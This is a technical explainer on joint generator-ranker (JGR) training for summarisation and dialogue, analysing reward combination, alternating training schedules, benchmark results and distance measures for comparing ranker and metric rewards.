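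To make both signals affect training, a developer can divide each one by its own standard deviation before adding them. Ichihara and colleagues do this, and *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a further normalisation across the whole batch. Without that further step, the four candidates' advantages become 2.21, 0.11, 0.71 and −3.02. Training now makes the second candidate slightly more probable, though it still favours the third over the second.

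Ichihara and colleagues tested the method on English–Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, meaning easy vocabulary. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small general language model, and had GPT-4o-mini compare its translations with those of the untrained model. A win rate of 50% means no change.

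| Training | Accuracy (BLEURT) | Readability | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| Sum, divided by its standard deviation (GRPO) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Sum, no division (Dr. GRPO) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| Each reward divided separately | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Under GRPO, the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually wrote its output in English. GRPO also lowered the accuracy score with two other base models, but the judge still preferred their output after training to their output before it.

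Rewards that add a rule-based score to a learned score, the closest parallels to JGR, have similar problems. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) combines yes-or-no checks of medical answers with the unbounded scores of a reward model, and warns that the component with the larger range can mask the other. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), training an image generator on only a learned preference score or only a checklist made it worse on the other. Normalising each reward separately before adding them raised the checklist score by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%. *Two is better than one* (2026) found that normalising after adding lowered accuracy, because one of its two rewards influenced the update roughly ten times as much as the other.

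Separate scaling can turn chance matches of wording into large advantages. If four summaries differ by only a point or two of ROUGE, the metric's standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it magnifies those differences. *Quark Medical Alignment* avoids this by measuring each reward's average and standard deviation once, before training starts, and keeping those values fixed. In JGR, the fixed values would go out of date each time the ranker was retrained.

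The metric also may not need equal weight. Readability alone is a poor guide to translation, so letting it dominate did harm. In JGR, however, the dominant signal may be the better one.

### Which reward raised the score

Shen and colleagues trained BART on CNN/DailyMail with each reward alone and with both, and compared the results with those of two older reinforcement learning methods, self-critical and actor-critic training. Self-critical training usually uses the reward of the generator's greedy output as the baseline, while actor-critic training uses a baseline from a second network that learns to predict the reward. The scores are averages of three ROUGE measures.

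| Training | Average ROUGE | Change from BART |
|---|---|---|
| BART, likelihood only | 35.45 | – |
| Self-critical | 35.43 | −0.02 |
| Actor-critic | 36.25 | +0.80 |
| JGR, metric reward only | 35.54 | +0.09 |
| JGR, ranker reward only | 37.85 | +2.40 |
| JGR, both rewards | 37.93 | +2.48 |

The ranker's reward alone produced 97% of the gain. Using ROUGE as the reward hardly raised ROUGE scores, which is odd because the model was tested on the same metric it was trained to improve.

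Adding the metric to the ranker gained only 0.08 points, which could easily be due to chance. A better reason to use both is that, over three runs, scores on the development set (articles held back to monitor training) were steadier with the combined reward than with the ranker's alone. But three runs are few, and steadiness matters less because the released code saves the generator at intervals and keeps the version with the best ROUGE-1 on the development set, so a run can still produce its best generator even if its scores later drop.

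The case for combining rewards is clearer when the metric is a pass-or-fail check. If every candidate in a group passes or every one fails, all the advantages are zero and the generator learns nothing from that input. *PAPO* (2026) reports that the share of such groups rose from about 40% to 69% as a seven-billion-parameter model trained. A graded score from a ranker can separate candidates that tie on the check. ROUGE is already graded and rarely produces ties, so this reason hardly applies to summarisation.

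### How a ranker can teach more than its labels

The ranker learned from ROUGE labels, yet training the generator on the ranker's scores worked far better than training it on ROUGE. The evaluation also used ROUGE, and a quality that ROUGE ignores can't by itself raise a ROUGE score, so Shen and colleagues' view that the ranker captures meaning beyond word overlap can't fully explain the gain. The ranker must have made it easier for the generator to learn to write summaries that score well on ROUGE. There are several plausible reasons for this, but the ablation doesn't separate them, so they are all conjecture.

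One possible explanation is that the ranker smooths out the chance matches of wording in ROUGE scores. The reference is not one of its inputs, so it has to learn which features of a summary go with high scores across thousands of articles, and the chance matches tend to average out. They would also average out for a generator trained directly on ROUGE, but only after more samples. If so, the generator should learn faster from the ranker, and the ranker's advantage should shrink with longer training.

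Rewarding overlap with the reference summaries may mostly teach the generator what it already learned from them in likelihood training, and reproducing their particular phrases doesn't help it summarise new articles. A ranker that scores a summary using only the article, without a reference, may reward habits that carry over to new articles, such as putting the main news first. But the ranker is trained on the same articles as the generator, so it can also memorise its training data.

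The gap of 2.31 points between the two rewards could reflect their scale as well as their content. In the worked example, the metric's part of the advantage is at most 0.15 in size, while the ranker's is as large as 1.00. If the actual rewards differed in the same way, the metric-only run had a much weaker reinforcement term beside the same likelihood loss, and the generator would have stayed close to BART however good the metric was. Rescaling the metric's scores to match the ranker's spread and training again would test this, but none of the runs in the table did so.

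### The number of candidates

Shen and colleagues also varied how many candidates the generator wrote per article during its own training, and got the best result with eight. Their released training command also uses eight, and the generator learns from all of them, not just the best and worst.

More candidates give a more reliable average to compare each reward with. The random error in that average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of candidates, so going from two to eight halves it, and halving it again would take 32. This explains why the benefit levels off, but not why more than eight candidates would do worse. The decline may be noise between runs.

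The amount of computation, however, rises in proportion to the number of candidates per article. With the settings in the released command, one update of the generator covers 64 articles. With eight candidates per article, the generator has to write 512 summaries for each update, and the ranker has to score them all.

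## Alternating the updates of ranker and generator

In JGR, the ranker learns from the generator's candidates and the generator learns from the ranker's scores, so every update to one model leaves the other slightly out of date. JGR handles this by training one model for a few hundred steps while keeping the other fixed, then switching their roles.

### A run on CNN/DailyMail

Shen and colleagues set out the procedure as Algorithm 1 in their paper. With their settings for CNN/DailyMail, a run goes as follows, where an epoch is one pass through the training set:

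1. BART trains on the human summaries by likelihood for five epochs.
2. BART writes 16 candidate summaries for each of the 287,113 training articles, about 4.6 million in all.
3. The ranker trains on these stored candidates for three epochs. At 64 articles per update, that makes about 13,500 updates.
4. The ranker trains for another 500 updates on new candidates. For each update, the generator writes 16 candidates for each of 64 articles, and the ranker learns from the best one and the worst two.
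5. The generator trains for 500 updates while the ranker stays fixed. For each update, it writes eight new candidates for each of 64 articles and learns from their combined metric and ranker rewards, along with the human summaries.
6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat.

Algorithm 1 repeats the cycle until the model converges. The training command in the code repository of Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA) instead runs for three epochs and tests the generator on the development set every 1,000 steps. Each iteration has 1,000 steps, 500 of them for the ranker, which matches the two blocks of 500 in the paper. If the three epochs include both models' steps, the run has about 13 cycles, and each model gets roughly 6,500 updates after its warm-up.

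The ranker's first round is about 27 times as long as each of its later blocks. The ranker starts as RoBERTa with new, untrained layers on top, so its early scores are close to random, and a generator trained on them would learn mostly noise. Shen and colleagues give a similar reason, that the ranker should start with a generally sensible ranking function. They also raise its learning rate gradually over the first fifth of that first round. The later blocks only have to adjust the ranker to changes in the generator.

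During training, the generator samples candidates from its probabilities without excluding unlikely words. During testing, it uses beam search with 16 beams, and the ranker can pick from the 16 resulting summaries. Beam search tends to produce near-copies of one probable text, so the ranker trains on more varied candidates than it chooses from in testing. This mismatch matters less when the ranker's scores serve as rewards, because the ranker is then scoring sampled candidates like those it trained on.

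### Settings for the four datasets

| Setting | CNN/DailyMail | SAMSum | SQuAD 1.1 | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | News summaries | Conversation summaries | Question generation | Dialogue |
| Training examples | 287,113 | 14,731 | 75,722 | 122,499 |
| Ranker's first round, epochs | 3 | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Ranker steps per block | 500 | 231 | 250 | 500 |
| Generator steps per block | 500 | 231 | 250 | 500 |
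| Inputs per step in the blocks | 64 | 64 | 32 | 64 |
| Ranker learning rate | $1\times10^{-5}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $1\times10^{-5}$ | $1\times10^{-5}$ |
| Generator learning rate | $5\times10^{-5}$ | $1\times10^{-5}$ | $5\times10^{-5}$ | $5\times10^{-5}$ |
| Alternating training, epochs | 3 | 10 | 3 | 3 |

The learning rate controls how far each update moves a model's parameters. On three of the datasets, the generator keeps the rate from its likelihood warm-up, which is five times the ranker's. Both rates are lower on SAMSum, where training repeats each example more often because there are far fewer of them.

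On each dataset, the generator and the ranker train in blocks of equal length, but the share of the training set that a block covers differs widely between datasets. On SAMSum, 231 steps cover the whole training set once. On CNN/DailyMail, 500 steps cover 32,000 articles, or 11% of the training set, so the ranker adjusts to the latest generator on a different part of the data each time.

### How long each block should last

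Shen and colleagues report one schedule per dataset and do not compare block lengths, so claims about the effects of other lengths rest mostly on reasoning.

If the ranker's blocks are too short, it can't keep up with changes in the generator's output. Suppose the ranker has learned from the first candidates that longer summaries tend to score higher on ROUGE. The generator's next block then makes its summaries longer, until the extra words no longer match anything in the reference. The new candidates are evidence against the ranker's rule, since the longest are now among the worst, but a few updates may not be enough for the ranker to unlearn it. The generator would then keep lengthening its summaries in the next block.

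Ranker blocks that are too long spread the scores further apart, which makes the generator's updates larger and reduces the metric's share of the reward. The ranker also trains only on the latest candidates, so once the generator stops making a mistake, the ranker gets no more examples of it. After enough updates, the ranker might stop penalising the mistake, and the generator could then start making it again.

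Very short blocks of generator updates keep the ranker's training data fresh, but the reward changes before the generator has learned much from it. Such short blocks can still work. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) describes a schedule of one generator update followed by a few updates to a critic, a model that predicts the final reward from a partly finished text. The critic updates change only its last layers, so they take much less compute than retraining a whole ranker.

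Long generator blocks are the most worrying, because a long enough block amounts to training on a frozen ranker, and Shen and colleagues got a worse generator when they did that. In a block of 500 updates on CNN/DailyMail, the ranker scores 256,000 summaries without learning from any of them. The last of these come from a generator that has been updated 500 times since the ranker last trained.

Some experimental evidence suggests that fresh data helps the scorer. *PAG* (2025) compared two ways of training a small language model to judge answers to mathematics questions. One used a fixed set of answers that the model had written before training, and the other used new answers that it wrote after every update. The model trained on new answers judged more effectively. The comparison covers only these two extremes, so it doesn't show how many generator updates a ranker can safely miss.

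*MATRIX* (2025) does compare intervals for training an agent to use software tools. An interval of 500 gave the best answer accuracy, 65.38%, while 200 gave too little variety in the data and 1,000 made the agent adapt too slowly. This is only an analogy for JGR, because the interval in *MATRIX* sets how much new data the agent gathers before its own update. The match with JGR's 500 steps is probably a coincidence.

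### Results on the four datasets

The table compares BART after likelihood training alone, the jointly trained generator, and the ranker's pick from that generator's 16 beam-search outputs. BLEU-1, BLEU-2 and BLEU-4 count matching runs of up to one, two and four words. Distinct-1 is the number of different words as a percentage of all words in the model's replies, and Distinct-2 is the same for word pairs, so higher scores mean more variety.

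| Dataset | Measure | BART | JGR generator | Ranker's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-1 | 44.16 | 46.86 | 47.63 |
| | ROUGE-2 | 21.28 | 23.18 | 23.59 |
| | ROUGE-L | 40.90 | 43.74 | 44.50 |
| SAMSum | ROUGE-1 | 52.86 | 53.85 | 54.30 |
| | ROUGE-2 | 28.24 | 29.22 | 29.48 |
| | ROUGE-L | 48.57 | 49.93 | 50.51 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | ROUGE-L | 51.46 | 52.79 | 53.57 |
| | BLEU-4 | 23.14 | 24.52 | 24.73 |
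| | METEOR | 26.56 | 26.46 | 26.97 |
| PersonaChat | BLEU-1 | 49.9 | 52.5 | 53.3 |
| | BLEU-2 | 40.0 | 43.2 | 43.5 |
| | Distinct-1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| | Distinct-2 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 8.0 |

In their introduction, Shen and colleagues report a gain of 3 ROUGE points on CNN/DailyMail. This holds for the average of the three ROUGE scores only if the ranker also picks the output. The average then rose by 3.12 points, compared with 2.48 for the generator alone. ROUGE-2 rose by 2.31 points with the ranker picking the output and by 1.90 without it. The introduction also reports a gain of 3.5 BLEU points on PersonaChat, which is the gain in BLEU-2 when the ranker picks the output. The generator alone gained 3.2 points.

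The gains are smaller on the other two datasets. The generator's average ROUGE rose by 1.11 points on SAMSum, and its METEOR score fell slightly on SQuAD. Nearly all these measures also appear in the formulas used to grade the ranker's training candidates. The table therefore shows that JGR raises the scores it trains on, which is weaker evidence of quality than a rise in an independent measure would be.

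Shen and colleagues suggest that Distinct-2 drops on PersonaChat because the ranker scores candidates individually, while Distinct-2 depends on all the replies together. If a chatbot answers a hundred different people with "i love to read and go hiking", none of those replies repeats a word pair, but together they have very little variety. A score computed for each reply separately can't penalise this repetition across replies.

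Shen and colleagues tested whether JGR's gain on CNN/DailyMail could have come just from extra training on generated text. They had BART write one summary for each training article, then trained it further on both those summaries and the human ones. This raised the average ROUGE score by 0.15 or 0.11 points, depending on the order of training, compared with 2.48 for JGR. The comparison isn't quite fair, because JGR's generator learns from eight new candidates each time it sees an article, but it makes extra text unlikely to explain most of the gain.

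### Why the ranker adds less after joint training

Before joint training, using the ranker to select outputs raised BART's average ROUGE score on CNN/DailyMail from 35.45 to 36.69, a gain of 1.24 points. After joint training, selecting with the updated ranker raised the generator's score from 37.93 to 38.57, a gain of 0.64 points.

Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to the generator's improvement. A better generator writes good candidates more often, so its candidates are closer in quality, which gives the ranker harder examples to learn from.

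A simple model helps separate the possible causes. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the candidates' quality for one article, $\rho$ the correlation between the ranker's scores and that quality, and $d$ the amount by which the generator's own first choice already beats the average candidate. If scores and quality follow a normal distribution and the 16 candidates are independent, then

$$\text{gain} \approx 1.77\,\rho\,\sigma - d,$$

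where 1.77 is the expected maximum of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 4$ ROUGE points and $\rho = 0.25$, the ranker's pick beats the average candidate by about 1.8 points. If $\sigma$ falls to 3, the figure falls to 1.3, even though the ranker is as accurate as before. Beam-search candidates are far from independent, so the formula shows only the direction of each effect.

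Shen and colleagues' explanation involves a lower $\sigma$ and perhaps a lower $\rho$, but $d$ probably rises as well. Joint training makes the texts that the ranker scores highly more probable, so the generator's first choice is more often one that the ranker would have picked. In that case, the generator has learned part of what the ranker contributed.

Runs with different numbers of candidates per article show the same pattern:

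| Candidates per article | Generator's average ROUGE | Ranker's pick | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.20 | 37.52 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 36.81 | 37.87 | 1.06 |
| 6 | 37.37 | 38.37 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 37.93 | 38.57 | 0.64 |

The ranker added less as the generator improved, but XSum was an exception. On this collection of BBC articles, which is in the 2022 version of the paper but not the 2023 version, the ranker's gain rose slightly after joint training, from 0.76 to 0.89. The generator used here, PEGASUS, had improved by only 0.73 points, so its candidates may not have become much more similar.

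Making the candidates more varied doesn't necessarily restore the gain. Shen and colleagues tried diverse beam search, which favors candidates that differ from each other, but the ranker's pick was worse than with ordinary beam search, and the generator's own output got worse with more than four beams. With ordinary beam search, adding beams improved the ranker's pick but not the generator's own output.

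JGR's first ranker added 1.24 points to BART's score, less than the rankers of Liu and Liu (2.00) and of Ravaut and colleagues (2.08) added to the same model. Yet JGR's generator scored 37.93 without a ranker at test time, while BART with the ranker of Ravaut and colleagues scored 37.53. A developer can therefore leave out JGR's ranker after training and keep most of the benefit.

### The cost of sampling and of a second model

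Likelihood training needs no generated text, and it processes all the words of a reference in parallel. JGR's generator produces its candidates one token at a time, which is slow. On CNN/DailyMail, it generates 1,024 summaries for each ranker update and 512 for each of its own updates, for a total of 768,000 per cycle. Over 13 cycles, it generates about 10 million summaries, in addition to the 4.6 million for the ranker's first round.

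Two thirds of the summaries in a cycle are generated in the ranker's block, where the program discards 13 of every 16 after grading them. The program could generate fewer summaries by training the ranker on the eight candidates per article that the generator has already written during its own block. Some of these would be up to 500 updates old, and the best and worst of eight are usually closer together than the best and worst of 16, so the ranker's examples would probably be noisier.

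Both models also have to stay in memory throughout, because each block uses one to train the other. BART-large and RoBERTa-large together have about 0.8 billion parameters. Ordinary training stores four numbers per parameter (its value, its gradient and two running averages for the optimiser). At four bytes per number, this takes about 12 gigabytes, plus the memory for processing the texts. Shen and colleagues trained on a single machine with eight A100 GPUs, which could hold this easily.

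Two models of seven billion parameters each would need about 224 gigabytes by the same arithmetic, more than two 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. Only one model learns at a time, so a developer could move the other's gradients and running averages out of GPU memory between blocks. *PAG* avoids the second model by using one model to write and judge answers.

At test time, the generator already uses a search with 16 beams to produce its ordinary output, so the candidates require no extra computation. To pick one, the ranker processes the article 16 times, once with each candidate, which gains 0.64 points on CNN/DailyMail.

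## Comparing ranker rewards with metric rewards by Wasserstein distance

Shen and colleagues also trained a generator on the scores of a frozen ranker, and it performed much worse than the jointly trained one. To find out why, they measured the Wasserstein distance between the ranker's rewards and the metric's rewards throughout training. With the frozen ranker, the distance became very large, and they concluded that the ranker was probably giving candidates the wrong rewards. That may well be true, but the distance alone can't establish it, because it ignores which candidate received which reward.

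### How to compute the distance

The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance by which the values of one distribution must move to turn it into another. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) gives the general definition, which for single numbers is

$$W_1(\mu, \nu) = \inf_{\gamma} \int |a - b| \, d\gamma(a, b).$$

Here $\gamma$ is a transport plan, which sets how much of the distribution $\mu$ moves from each value $a$ to each value $b$ of the distribution $\nu$. The $\inf$ takes the smallest value over all such plans.

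With two sets of $n$ numbers, the cheapest plan is easy to find. Sort both sets, match the lowest with the lowest, the next with the next, and so on, then average the absolute differences:

$$W_1 = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_{(i)} - b_{(i)}|,$$

where $a_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest number in its set. Sorting works because crossing two matches never saves anything. To turn 1 and 4 into 2 and 6, for instance, the sorted plan moves the numbers by 1 and 2, while the crossed plan moves them by 5 and 2.

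The table sorts the two sets of scores from the earlier worked example with four summaries.

| Place in the order | Metric score | Ranker score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.15 | −0.6 | 0.75 |
| Second lowest | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Second highest | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Highest | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.80 |

The average difference is 0.575, which is the Wasserstein distance. In the row for the second lowest scores, the 0.30 belongs to the third summary and the 0.1 to the second. Comparing each summary's metric score with its own ranker score gives a slightly larger average difference, 0.60.

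*Nested-Wasserstein Self-Imitation Learning for Sequence Generation*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, applies the Wasserstein distance to texts and to generators. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) applies it to two generators' next-token probabilities, and *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) applies it to a model's internal states. These comparisons all differ from the one between two sets of rewards.

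### JGR with a frozen ranker

To build the frozen version, Shen and colleagues first trained BART on the human summaries by maximum likelihood, then fully trained the ranker on candidates BART generated. They kept the ranker fixed while training the generator with the same reinforcement learning as in JGR. They state that the only difference between the two versions is that JGR alternates between training the generator and the ranker.

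| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average | Average for the ranker's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only (BART) | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 | 35.45 | 36.69 |
| Frozen ranker | 45.02 | 21.83 | 42.40 | 36.42 | 36.46 |
| Joint training | 46.86 | 23.18 | 43.74 | 37.93 | 38.57 |

The generator trained with the frozen ranker still gained 0.97 points over BART, about 39% of the 2.48 points that joint training gained. But a developer could have done slightly better without reinforcement learning, by using JGR's ranker, after its first round of training, to choose among plain BART's candidates. That method scored the 36.69 in the first row.

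The joint ranker receives thousands of further updates after its first round, so some of its advantage over the frozen ranker may come from extra training instead of fresher candidates. Giving the frozen ranker the same number of extra updates on BART's old candidates would separate the two causes. Shen and colleagues describe the frozen ranker as fully trained, which makes extra training a less likely explanation.

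After the generator had trained against the frozen ranker, using that ranker to pick the output added only 0.04 points. This could mean that the ranker had lost its accuracy on the new candidates, that the generator's first choice was already the one the ranker ranked highest, or that the candidates had become so alike that the choice hardly mattered.

There is direct evidence that the candidates became alike. Shen and colleagues measured their similarity with self-BLEU, the average BLEU score between all pairs of an article's $K$ candidates:

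$$\text{self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \text{BLEU}(\hat y_i, \hat y_j).$$

Self-BLEU uses each candidate in turn as the reference for every other one, and a higher score means less variety. With the frozen ranker, self-BLEU rose rapidly after the generator had trained for 1,000 steps. It never rose rapidly in the joint run, where the ranker trains again after every 500 generator steps.

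A second measure, self-Distinct-2, followed the same pattern. It divides the number of different word pairs in an article's candidates by the total number of words. Suppose that eight candidates have seven words each. If all eight are the same sentence, they contain 6 different pairs in 56 words, for a score of 0.11. If no pair occurs twice, the score is 48/56, or 0.86. Under the frozen ranker, the score dropped quickly after the same 1,000 steps, while under joint training it stayed fairly high. Shen and colleagues write in their introduction that joint training increases diversity, but the curves support only the weaker claim that it avoids the loss seen with a frozen ranker.

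The generator learns little from near-copies, because their advantages are close to zero. The summaries may be similar because a frozen ranker always scores the same kind of summary highest for an article. Each update makes that kind more probable, and neither of JGR's rewards for summaries includes a bonus for variety. Retraining the ranker changes which kind scores highest, which may keep the generator from concentrating its probability on one text. Shen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

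The frozen run's score of 36.42 may also come from early in training. Shen and colleagues' released code for JGR keeps the version with the best development-set score. If they did the same for the frozen run, the version they scored could date from before the candidates became so similar.

### What made the distance grow

Shen and colleagues plotted the average Wasserstein distance between ranker rewards and metric rewards at intervals during training. The distance stayed within a range under joint training but grew "extremely high" with the frozen ranker. They infer that the frozen ranker might not assign proper rewards.

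With the weights that Shen and colleagues list for CNN/DailyMail, which are almost the same as those in the code's grading formula, the test scores in the table correspond to metric rewards of about 2.97 for BART, 3.05 for the frozen version and 3.19 for the joint one. These figures are for beam-search output. Sampled training candidates usually score lower, but on the same scale. Because the average metric reward starts near 3 and can't go below zero, a drop in it can add only about 3 to the distance, even if the summaries become worthless.

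A much larger rise must therefore come from changes in the ranker's scores. A frozen ranker always gives the same text the same score, so its scores can change only if the candidates do. Since the generator was being trained to raise those scores, they probably rose a lot while ROUGE rose slightly.

Exploitation would produce this pattern, but so could real improvement. The ranker's scale is arbitrary, so an improvement that adds 0.1 to the metric score might add 2 to the ranker's. Shen and colleagues did not test which explanation was correct. They compared the full JGR with BART on three measures outside the training formula and in a human evaluation, but reported neither comparison for the frozen version.

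### Opposite rankings at distance zero

Suppose the metric gives four candidates rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the ranker gives them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The two sorted lists are identical, so the Wasserstein distance is 0, even though the ranker ranks the candidates in reverse order. A generator trained on this ranker alone would learn to write more like the worst candidate. JGR's combined reward would be 0.5 for all four candidates, so every advantage would be zero and the reinforcement learning term would have no effect.

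Now suppose the ranker gives 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.4. The distance is 5, although the ranker orders the candidates correctly and gives them the same advantages as the metric does.

JGR should produce an offset like this because the softmax loss doesn't fix the overall level of the ranker's scores. If those scores centred on zero, their distance from a metric reward that averages about 3 would be about 3 even with a perfect ranking. The height of the band in the joint run is therefore a poor measure of ranking quality.

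*STARC*, an Alignment Forum post about comparing reward functions, describes a related problem with Euclidean distance, which does compare the two rewards of each item. Multiplying a reward by a large constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing which behaviour is best. Shrinking a reward towards zero brings it arbitrarily close to its negative, even though the best behaviour under one is the worst under the other. A useful measure must therefore compare the rewards item by item and also be unaffected by their scale.

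Standardising each set of rewards, as GRPO does within a group, removes differences in level and scale. The ranker that was 5 too high then has a distance of 0, and the reversed ranker still has a distance of 0. For the four summaries in the worked example, standardising lowers the distance from 0.575 to 0.21, although the ranker still puts the second and third in the wrong order. The remaining 0.21 comes from differences in the shape of the two sets, such as how far the lowest score lies from the rest.

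Shen and colleagues don't state whether they standardised the rewards. Their description of the curve suggests that they didn't, or at least that they didn't do so afresh at each interval. If $r$ is the correlation between two sorted, standardised lists, then

$$W_1 \le \sqrt{2 - 2r} \le \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41,$$

because two sorted lists can't have a negative correlation. A distance with a ceiling of 1.41 could hardly grow "extremely high".

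The steady curve under joint training is also weaker evidence than it looks because JGR keeps retraining the ranker on labels from the metric, which pulls the ranker's order towards the metric's. Agreement between the two on the latest candidates would therefore show that the retraining worked as intended, but not that the rewards are right where ROUGE is wrong. The frozen ranker is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it gets no such correction.

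*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a Wasserstein distance that keeps each reward paired with its response. It lists the rewards of all the responses to a prompt as a vector, with a fixed position for each response. It then considers distributions over these vectors within a set Wasserstein distance of the learned reward, and measures how far a policy falls short of the best policy under them. Because the distance compares whole vectors, a list of rewards and its reverse no longer have a distance of zero. For example, (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) are 0.8 apart if we add up the absolute differences at each position. The distance still depends on the level and scale of the rewards. The method uses it to make training cautious about errors in the reward, whereas Shen and colleagues used theirs to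 diagnose a run.

### Rank correlation and the best candidate

Kendall's $\tau$ compares two rankings pair by pair. For $n$ candidates with metric rewards $m_i$ and ranker rewards $s_i$,

$$\tau = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \operatorname{sgn}(m_i - m_j)\,\operatorname{sgn}(s_i - s_j),$$

where sgn is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. Each pair adds 1 if both rewards put it in the same order and subtracts 1 if they don't. The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which uses $\tau$ to compare learned rewards with true ones in robotics, notes that 0.5 means 75% of pairs are in the right order.

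A simpler measure is how often the ranker gives its highest score to the metric's best candidate. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) defines ranking accuracy as the share of inputs on which the best output scores above all the others. With eight candidates, a ranker that scored at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

The table shows these measures for five possible rankers, each scoring candidates whose metric rewards are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The last column gives the Pearson distance, which ranges from 0 for perfectly correlated scores to 1 for perfectly negatively correlated ones.

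| Ranker rewards | Wasserstein | Wasserstein, standardised | Kendall's $\tau$ | Same best candidate | Pearson distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | No | 1 |
| 5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 5.4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Yes | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.25 | 0 | 1 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | No | 0.32 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | Yes | 0.32 |

The standardised Wasserstein distance is 0 in every row. Kendall's $\tau$ is the same whether the ranker swaps the best two candidates or the worst two, so it is useful to record agreement on the best candidate as well. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) addresses the same problem in ranking whole models by using a weighted $\tau$ in which mistakes near the top count for more.

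Rank correlation also depends on how different the candidates are. *Rewarding DINO* reports a much lower $\tau$ on random robot movements than on expert ones, because rewards stay low throughout a random attempt and neighbouring moments differ very little. A ranker's $\tau$ would similarly fall as self-BLEU rises, even if the ranker were no worse, because it would be ordering near-copies. When computing pairwise accuracy, *Rewarding DINO* leaves out pairs whose true rewards differ by less than 0.01, and a check on ROUGE needs a similar threshold.

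### How much agreement predicts

Even a measure that keeps the pairs together only weakly predicts how well a generator will train. Shang and colleagues trained four language models of one to three billion parameters, each with 13 reward models, and used scores from a separate reward model as a stand-in for true quality. They then checked whether the reward models with higher ranking accuracy produced larger gains in those scores.

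They also tried a version of accuracy that ignores harmless mistakes. When the ranker puts a worse text above the best one, the mistake doesn't count if every worse text still scores below the generator's average reward. Those texts have negative advantages, so training will usually make them less probable. This version usually predicted the gains better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

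Shang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why some disagreement with the true reward can help. In their simplified model, training raises the log-odds of a text at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Suppose the best text has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.30, and all the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the advantages of the first two are 1.44 and 1.24. The rate is then 0.014 for the best text and 0.37 for the mediocre one, about 26 times as high, so the generator can keep producing mostly the mediocre text for a long time. If a ranker wrongly gives the mediocre text −1, its advantage falls just below zero and training shifts probability to the best text.

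The proof covers a single input and a much simpler model than BART. But it offers another possible reason why the generator learned so much better from JGR's ranker than from the metric, and it means that a departure from the metric isn't always a fault.

The spread of the scores also matters, and neither $\tau$ nor ranking accuracy depends on it. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), the variance of the reward across the starting generator's outputs correlated strongly with how much the learned and true rewards rose during training. Training on some learned rewards worked better than training on the true reward for the first few epochs, but with longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

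### EPIC and the Pearson distance

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) for comparing two rewards without training a policy on either. It has two stages. The first removes reward shaping, meaning bonuses along the way that cancel out over a whole attempt and so don't change which behaviour is best. The second computes the Pearson distance between what remains,

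$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation. Adding a constant to either reward or multiplying it by a positive number leaves $D$ unchanged. For the four summaries in the worked example, $\rho$ is 0.82 and $D$ is 0.30.

JGR's ranker scores only finished texts, so EPIC's first stage has no intermediate bonuses to remove. For the candidates of one article, EPIC therefore reduces to the Pearson distance. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a similar simplification for rewards that depend only on the state an agent reaches. Skipping that stage also avoids the main criticism of EPIC, made in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), that the first stage evaluates a learned reward on situations outside its training data, where its values are unreliable. *Reward Distance Comparisons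 Under Transition Sparsity* likewise finds EPIC rigorous in theory but weak in practice.

The calculation has to stay within one article. Gleave and colleagues show that if a reward has a different offset for each starting point, a correlation over all the data together can take almost any value. Take two articles with two candidates each:

| Article | Metric rewards | Ranker rewards | Correlation within the article |
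|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20, 0.30 | 1.1, 1.0 | −1 |
| Second | 0.60, 0.70 | 5.1, 5.0 | −1 |
| Both together | – | – | 0.96 (pooled) |

The ranker is wrong about both articles, but the pooled correlation is nearly perfect because the second article's scores are higher overall on both scales. JGR's loss allows this kind of offset.

### Which candidates to check

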